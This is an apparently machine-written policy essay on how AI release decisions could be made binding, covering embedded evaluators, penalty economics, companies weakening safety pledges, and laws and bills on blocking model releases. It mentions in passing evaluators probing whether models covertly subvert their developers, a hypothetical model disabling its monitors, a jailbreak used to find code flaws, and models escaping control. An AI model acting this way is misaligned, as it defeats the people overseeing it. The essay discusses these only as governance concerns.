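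- **Apollo Research** examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** studies models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** carries out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

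Evaluators of this kind could give a release body much better information. They can see training data, source code and intermediate versions of a model, and question the researchers who built it. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, probably more time than the committee's part-time members can give to a single question. Apollo's staff will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use.

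The access has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

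Even with more complete access, an evaluator could not stop a release. Suppose Apollo found that a model had tried to disable its monitors during internal use. Apollo could warn OpenAI and later publish a report, but OpenAI would decide whether to launch in the meantime. In the earlier formula, evaluators raise s, the chance that somebody flags an unsafe model, but do not directly change c, the chance that a flag leads to a hold. The prospect of an embarrassing report might raise c a little, though less if the report comes out after the launch.

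Giving the evaluators a veto would connect the evidence to the decision, but it would create other problems. OpenAI chose these four organisations and could choose more agreeable ones next time. Researchers might also talk less openly to someone who could block their project. And an organisation that specialises in one kind of test isn't well placed to weigh all the risks and benefits of a release.

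A better arrangement would let the release body choose the evaluators, set their questions and receive their unredacted reports. It could then refuse to approve a launch until it had read them. OpenAI's committee may already be able to do much of this. The nonprofit's board can insist that the company provide the resources, and the committee has delayed models before while waiting for data.

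## Making the commitment hold when it becomes costly

A release body with good members and good information can still lose its power if the company rewrites the policy it applies. The company has the most reason to do this when a hold is about to cost it a lot of money. A designer therefore has to work out what consequences the company would face for breaking the commitment, and who would impose them.

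### Why a sensible promise stops being attractive

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when it is made may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to a well-meaning government that knows what its policies will do and never changes its aims. In one of its examples, the public would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if houses were built there, protecting them with dams would be worth the cost. The government announces that it won't build dams. People expect it to give in, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams because that has become the better choice.

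In their two-period model, people make a decision x₁ before the government settles its later policy p₂. A government that waits will treat x₁ as fixed, so it leaves out one effect of its policy on the social outcome S:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (dS/dx₁)

The harm from waiting depends on how much the policy people expect affects their decisions, and on how much those decisions matter, including their effects on later ones. Waiting is harmless only if one of these is zero.

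At an AI company, product teams decide how much safety work to do months before anyone rules on a release. They will start early if they expect executives to enforce a criterion, but they will probably do less if they expect executives to give in. The executives will then have a finished model, a launch date and safeguards that need months of repair, and releasing may look like the best option even to an executive who cares about safety. Most of the harm from a bad release also falls on people outside the company, a more ordinary problem that the government in Kydland and Prescott's model doesn't have.

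Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that people can gain by giving up options in advance if others can see them do it. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) gives the example of a general who destroys a bridge so that his soldiers can't flee. An AI company can't easily do the equivalent because it still has the model and the servers. It can arrange to face penalties for a release, but it can't make the release impossible.

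### How large a penalty has to be

The figures in this example are invented. A developer promises to hold any model that fails a criterion. The promise makes it easier to recruit researchers and reassure regulators, which is worth $50 million. The developer estimates a one in ten chance that it will ever have to hold a model, at a net cost of $200 million. The expected cost is therefore $20 million, so the promise is worth making. If a model then fails, the developer has already had most of the benefit, and keeping the promise will cost it the full $200 million.

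The $200 million is the difference between two amounts. Delay would cost the firm $300 million in sales. Release would expose it to $100 million of expected liability, meaning the damages it might have to pay, weighted by the chance of paying them. Other people would bear a further $2 billion of expected harm that the firm would never have to pay for. The firm releases unless

qF > C − L

where C is the cost of delay, L is the expected liability, F is the penalty for breaking the promise, and q is the chance that someone detects the breach and imposes the penalty. The expected penalty, qF, has to exceed $200 million. If half of all breaches are detected, the penalty itself has to exceed $400 million.

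| Situation | Penalty needed to stop the release |
|---|---|
| Half of breaches detected | More than $400 million |
| Nine in ten detected, thanks to outside auditors | More than $222 million |
| One in ten detected | More than $2 billion |
| Half detected, but a rival's launch raises the cost of delay to $800 million | More than $1.4 billion |

A penalty of $500 million would be enough in the first case but not in the last, so it would fail when the pressure to release was greatest. A penalty just large enough to stop the firm would still not reflect the $2 billion of harm to others. The firm would weigh that harm as if it were its own only if the expected penalty equalled it, which means a penalty of $4 billion if half of breaches are detected.

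The penalty for breaking the commitment can be something other than a fine. Researchers may resign, customers may cancel contracts, and directors may lose their seats. Executives who would lose their jobs might take that risk more seriously than a fine that shareholders pay.

### What each mechanism costs to break

A company can bind itself in several ways. This table lists seven, roughly from the easiest to escape to the hardest.

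| Mechanism | How the company gets out | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Published promise | Announces a new policy | Criticism, and the loss of staff who believed the old one |
| Amendment procedure with notice | Announces the change and waits | The same, but before it can benefit from the change |
| Outside audit | Replaces the auditor or hides evidence | An adverse report that others can act on |
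| Charter duty | Amends the charter, or its directors ignore it | Lawsuits against directors, or their removal |
| Contract | Persuades the other party to waive it | Damages or a court order, if the other party sues |
| Agreement that a public authority can enforce in court | Persuades the authority to change it | A court order, and penalties for defying it |
| Statute | Persuades the legislature to change it | Whatever penalties the law provides |

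The order can change, because a statute with small fines may cost less to break than a contract with large damages. If half of breaches were detected, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add only $500,000 to the expected penalty, but the firm in the example would need $200 million.

An audit mainly raises q, so it is most useful alongside a mechanism that imposes a penalty. Its scope matters too. Stelling and colleagues found that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual outside audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that remit could confirm that the right people had signed a report on a model's safeguards without checking that the safeguards worked.

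The approval right of OpenAI's safety committee rests on a contract between a nonprofit and a company with largely the same directors. A contract offers little protection if the other party doesn't want to enforce it, and if these directors wanted to waive the right for one launch, mostly the same people would be deciding for both parties. The parallel agreement with California helps because the attorney general does not answer to those directors.

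Amendment procedures are easy to improve. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after a two-year delay, so that a government could not change them to suit the moment. AI companies give much less notice. Anthropic announced a rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026 and put it into effect the same day. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents the safety committee with material changes "for oversight" and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of making them. OpenAI could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new text and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

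Two years would be too long in a field where tests can become useless within months. A better rule would let a company tighten its policy immediately but make it wait, say, 90 days to loosen it. The company would also have to judge any model already in testing by the old policy. This would burden the company very little unless it wanted to change a criterion to approve a particular model.

Companies prefer the top of the table because breaking those commitments does them less harm. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992), Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan argue that abandoning a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, which is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A company that isn't sure it can meet a criterion has the same reason to publish a promise instead of signing a contract. Some of this caution is sensible, because a criterion can turn out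 to be wrong.

### Leaving an expensive way out

Central banks have a version of this problem. Governments are tempted to raise inflation for a short-term gain in employment, and because people expect this, wages and prices rise in advance. A government can reduce the problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker may respond badly to a severe recession or a bank run.

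In Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can dismiss or overrule the central banker, but doing so damages it politically. In normal times the damage outweighs the benefit, so the banker acts independently. In a crisis the benefit might be greater, and the banker, who knows this, gives way just enough to avoid being dismissed or overruled. The government therefore never has to use this power, and policy is more flexible than under a rigid rule and more credible than if the government decided everything itself.

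The same idea could apply to an override of a release body. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 models fail a criterion. In 90 cases the criterion is right, and each release would cost the public $1 billion. In the other ten, the test is faulty or the model is urgently needed, perhaps to repair software that criminals are already attacking, and each hold would cost the public $2 billion. The firm would gain $800 million per release in ten of the 100 cases and $200 million in each of the rest. An override costs the firm $500 million, so it uses one only in the ten cases where it would gain $800 million.

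| Arrangement | Public loss if the ten valuable releases are the ones the public needs | Public loss if the ten valuable releases are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule, no override | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Free discretion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Override costing $500 million | None | $30 billion |

If the firm gains most when the public does, the costly override beats both alternatives. In Lohmann's version, the body would foresee the override and approve those ten releases itself, so nobody would pay the $500 million. But if the firm gains most when a rival is about to launch, the override is worse than the rigid rule, because it lets through ten dangerous models and still leaves the ten useful ones on hold.

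The case in the second column seems the more realistic worry for an AI company, since competition can make a release valuable without making it safer. A flat penalty for overrides is therefore risky. The penalty should depend on the reason for the override, so somebody has to judge that reason.

Lohmann argues in later work that a commitment gets its force from an audience that will punish a breach. Voters can punish a breach severely but can't follow a complicated excuse, while specialists can tell a good excuse from a bad one but often have little power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small audience of experts, and its reputation did not suffer.

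An AI company has similar audiences. Customers and the press can seriously harm it, but they may punish a justified override as harshly as a reckless one. Its safety researchers and outside evaluators understand the evidence better but have less leverage. A state attorney general has legal power and could hire the expertise. An override rule could use all of them by requiring the company to announce any override immediately and give the evidence to evaluators and the attorney general. The rule would accept a faulty test as a reason for an override, but not a rival's launch date.

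None of this works if overrides are secret. Lohmann remarks that dismissed central bankers tend to make front-page news. The proceedings of OpenAI's safety committee are confidential, so overriding the committee might carry almost no penalty.

Lohmann also borrows the engineering idea of a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first under stress and be cheap to replace. For a release body, this could be a limited release, agreed in advance, to a few hundred vetted users with full monitoring. If the pressure to launch became overwhelming, the body could allow that release and still require any wider release to meet the criterion.

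### How AI companies loosened their pledges

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

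This is a fairly demanding escape clause. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. But OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using the clause, so outsiders would know if it did.

Anthropic had a similar clause in an earlier version of its policy. It reasoned that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, and wrote that in that case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Stelling and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and argue to the US government for regulation.

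Version 3.0 of the policy went much further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recalls that the company's safety levels originally "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Firstpost reports that under the new version Anthropic would "no longer abide by its commitment" to stop scaling or hold back new models, even if they outpaced its safety measures. Press coverage at the time also reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on its commitments related to competitors and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

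Anthropic publicly explained why it narrowed its safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never formed. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member welcomed a more flexible system than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The allusion is to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This only worked because the crew ignored his orders to untie him, whereas Anthropic could release itself from its commitment.

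On a narrow reading, Anthropic didn't break its promise, because its board approves the policy and the policy allowed for changes. But many close observers saw a broken commitment, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. The harm to Anthropic was apparently bearable, since investors bought its shares in a public offering nine months later. The harm to other companies' credibility may have been larger, and it did not fall on Anthropic.

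The new version improved oversight somewhat. It requires risk reports, some with external review, and an April 2026 amendment lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve the reviewers. In terms of the penalty example, Anthropic raised q but also removed much of the promise it could be caught breaking.

Other companies have loosened their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that "may" had replaced "would" in several places and that a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards had disappeared. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework no longer named the councils that review its most serious decisions, and it allowed the company to consider competitors' risks in deployment decisions. One threshold had previously given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an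 example, but now referred only to "substantially accelerating" it. The changes may have reflected better internal practice, but nobody outside the companies could tell without published reasons.

OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework in force when it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework with new legal requirements in mind. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever the new framework omits. For example, the older framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, but under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts.

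The criticism of the wording is fair, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's practice has weakened. OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra under the older framework about ten weeks after publishing the new one. The newer text also states firmly that if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further measures sufficiently reduce them. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its legal department oversees changes to the text.

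Cukierman and colleagues' argument suggests that the text California can enforce would be the softer of the two, because breaking it has heavier consequences. A law that makes companies keep their own promises therefore also needs to set a minimum for what they promise.

### Does stopping alone only help careless rivals?

Anthropic's argument is serious. If the most careful developer stops for a year and the others don't, the most capable models will come from companies that take less care. The careful developer may also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, and some of its influence over regulators. Semafor reported that in the same period the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

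But the argument is mainly about pausing development, and Anthropic's old pledge also covered delaying deployment. A company that keeps a model off the market while continuing its research loses sales but not much of its technical lead. A developer that is three months ahead would also still be six weeks ahead after a six-week hold, which is how long Anthropic delayed a model in November 2026. Most holds last only until someone has repaired a safeguard or rerun a test, so the argument applies to relatively few of them.

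It also assumes that a rival's release makes one's own nearly harmless. Let r be the chance that a rival releases a comparable model anyway, H the harm that the first such release does, and m the harm that a second release adds, as a fraction of H. A firm that releases then increases the expected harm by

H(1 − r + rm)

Suppose that H is $2 billion, as before, that a rival is 80% likely to release, and that a second release adds only a fifth as much harm as the first. The firm's own release still adds 36% of H, or $720 million, which is far more than the $300 million that a delay would cost. If the rival is instead 95% likely to release and a second release adds only 5% as much harm as the first, the firm's release adds about $195 million. The firm's own $100 million of liability brings the total to about $295 million, slightly less than the cost of delay. The argument succeeds in this case,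 but it needs a rival that is almost certain to release and a second release that adds almost no harm.

The value of m depends on the type of danger. A second model that gives amateurs the same instructions for a known weapon may add little harm, but if the danger is that the model itself attacks other systems, a second model running for millions of customers could add nearly as much harm as the first. The argument is also weaker for the leading company, because no comparable model is on the market yet.

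The formula leaves out two effects. A release may push rivals to hurry, which raises the harm. It may also reduce the harm if the careful firm's product takes customers from a more dangerous one. A company that relies on the competitor argument should have to provide evidence of the second effect, because every leading developer can make that argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them ever stops.

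### Promises that depend on what rivals do

If the difficulty is stopping alone, developers could promise to hold on condition that their rivals do too. Suppose two firms each have a model that fails the same criterion. If both hold, each loses only $60 million, because customers have nowhere else to go. A firm that releases alone wins $240 million of extra business and bears $100 million of liability. The invented results for one firm, in millions of dollars, are:

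| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds | −60 | −300 |
| Firm releases | +140 | −100 |

The firm is $200 million better off releasing, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both release and each loses $100 million, when each would have lost only $60 million if both had held. A firm that promises unconditionally to hold could lose $300 million if its rival releases. A conditional promise lets the firm release if its rival does, so the worst it can expect is a loss of $100 million.

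A commitment is much easier to sign if it binds a firm only while its rivals comply, but it is no easier to enforce. A firm whose rival is complying still gains $200 million by cheating, so it would need to expect a larger penalty to be deterred. Conditional commitments address the objection that careful firms lose out, but they don't replace the other mechanisms.

The firms would also have to know whether their rivals were keeping the commitment. A public launch is easy to see, but a rival could deploy a model internally or give it quietly to a few large customers. Evaluators such as METR, which already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle tell each company whether the other was complying without passing on secrets. Neither company has publicly given METR that task.

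The wording of the condition matters just as much. If each firm may drop to its rival's level, a small lapse by one can lead to a larger one by the other. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear this kind of collective decline. As written, OpenAI's clause guards against it by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. If both firms adopted that rule, neither could use the other's cuts as a reason to go lower still. The condition should also cover only the particular danger that the rival has released, and someone outside the launch team should decide whether a rival has triggered it.

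With more than two firms, one company that refuses to join could free all the others from the commitment. An agreement among competitors to delay products might also break competition law unless a government approved it.

OpenAI has long had a more generous conditional commitment, under which a rival's lead is a reason to stop rather than hurry. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI's agreements with the states require it to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, but Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that it still stands by this promise and explain how it would work. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and in 2026 it seems very unlikely to decide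 that Anthropic is.

A statute would bind every developer it covers, even those that refused to sign an agreement. OpenAI has asked for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the company's June 2026 blueprint, which would turn recent and pending state laws from California, New York and Illinois into a national framework. If such a law required developers to hold back any model that failed a criterion, a careful company would no longer have to trust its American rivals to stop, though it could still worry about foreign ones.

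## Giving a public authority the power to block

Several governments had passed laws on frontier models by the end of 2026, but most of these laws only let officials find out about a dangerous release or fine the company for it later.

### Four different powers

Suppose a developer intends to launch a model tomorrow although the model has failed one of the company's own criteria. What an authority can do about it tonight depends on which powers it has:

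| Power | What the authority can do before the launch | Example in law |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Read the developer's account of its tests | California's SB 53 |
| Require an audit | Read an independent account as well | The European Commission's right to have experts test a model |
| Punish a broken policy | Warn the developer that it will seek a fine | California's SB 53 |
| Stop a release | Order the developer to wait | US export controls, as the government used them in June 2026 |

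Disclosure, audits and fines all leave the launch decision with the company. A company may delay a release to avoid a scandal or a large fine, but one willing to accept both can go ahead. An authority that can stop releases also needs disclosure and audits to know which ones to stop.

### What the laws allow

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a purpose-built blocking power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

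For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. That is more than the $1.4 billion penalty needed in the earlier invented example of a release under pressure from a rival. It might therefore be enough, but only if the company expected the Commission to impose all of it.

The Act does not make developers wait for approval, so the Commission has to notice a danger and act on it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

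A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks (roughly, potential large-scale harms from the most capable models) acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or recalling the model. This is a release criterion with a consequence, but each signatory decides what counts as acceptable and whether its own model qualifies. How much this constrains companies depends on whether the Commission will challenge lenient judgements. There appears to be no public case of the Commission using Article 93 to withdraw a frontier model, though by the start of December it had held the power for only four months.

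California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its strongest power is to punish violations, by letting the state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks the framework it wrote for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute and describes that framework as largely an evolution of practices the company had followed for years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes the separate framework as evidence that a company will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real".

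California's November lawsuit against OpenAI also asks for an injunction. In principle a court could order the company to hold back a model, but the state would first have to persuade a judge.

Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Both bills might have improved the evidence available to a body that decides on releases, but in that form neither gave the state the power to stop a release.

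New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, its strongest power is to punish violations.

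In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York statutes as transparency legislation that his company, Anthropic, supported. Anthropic's summary of its own proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a power to block or deter deployment "beyond what exists in current law".

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government has used a law written for other purposes to stop a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

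The legal device, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is Part 744 of the export rules, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The essay calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. A company that challenged such an order might therefore win, but its model would be offline during the challenge.

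According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on these grounds would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

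The government's account is different but only slightly more detailed. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, later testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department.

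On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models. The government thus gained some influence over later launches without a new statute.

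It was clear who made the decision, and the order took effect immediately, but there was no published criterion, and outsiders have not seen the evidence. The order showed that a government can remove a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic objected to the process, but it wants Congress to create such a power by statute.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

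Federal review before release is otherwise voluntary. According to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It stopped the model only after release. The power to approve releases would have forced officials to object before the launch or allow it to proceed.

A request can also work when the company knows an order might follow. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

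On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what Trump calls super intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding. It could still help a little, because it is easier for a later statute to strengthen a board committee that already exists.

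Some members of Congress wanted more immediate action. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that GPT-6 Astra be removed from public use if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety. The government did not remove the model, and it had no obvious legal means of doing so apart from export controls.

### What Anthropic proposed in June and October

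In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft, which an authority certifies before they carry passengers. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

The accompanying Advanced AI Framework, by Anthropic (2026), fills in the details. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

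- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for legislators to combine. One optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which would leave much of the decision to the evaluators. The framework is also weaker than the aircraft analogy suggests, because it does not generally require developers to wait for the agency's consent before releasing a model. The fourth ground concerns models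 "as deployed", so the agency might often act only after release.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill based on the framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a much narrower power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal body could halt it.

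Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act on a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The requirement that harm be "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle. If a model gives an amateur useful help with a biological weapon, the attack might be many months away, and a judge could find the danger foreseeable but not imminent. The reported wording also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so lawyers could argue for weeks over a 1% chance of a thousand deaths.

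Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock finds the draft weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules, but better on auditors' access to information.

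Anthropic defended the draft, saying it translated the company's framework for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That test is sensible, and considerably looser than one based on imminent mass casualties. Cimino also promised to revise the parts that would override state law.

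### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation stronger than the draft bill. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do inside banks.

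Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. The rule would have narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work, and the regulator could extend the wait considerably.

To slow development further, Amodei would either limit the computing power companies use to increase capabilities or prohibit them from training and deploying models past certain thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for building safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would then have authority over training as well as release.

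Bullock liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own draft. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thought the proposed waits were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

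OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman proposed common safety standards. They also called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods and human abilities improved. At the first capability threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

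To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of a text, in order, the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is easy to calculate and changes smoothly. But it depends on the test text and on how the developer divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity is also a poor guide to danger, since two models could predict text equally well and differ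 greatly in how readily they attack other systems.

OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it accepts that interpreting these standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but it did not specify whose judgement or how the standards would be enforced.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
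|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, directly or through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's outline, November | A regulator | Tests find too much danger, or safeguards are missing at a threshold |
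| OpenAI's post, November | Not specified | The developer has not shown adequate safeguards at a threshold |

### The votes in Congress

Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier AI by the November elections. Several proposals were already circulating, including a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. After the elections, Bullock was still calling for somebody to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes.

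Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats, who have promised to regulate AI, won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is achievable. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, or for provisions attached to bills that Congress must pass anyway. These would mostly increase disclosure rather than give an authority the power to block a release.

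### Why a company should not judge its own product

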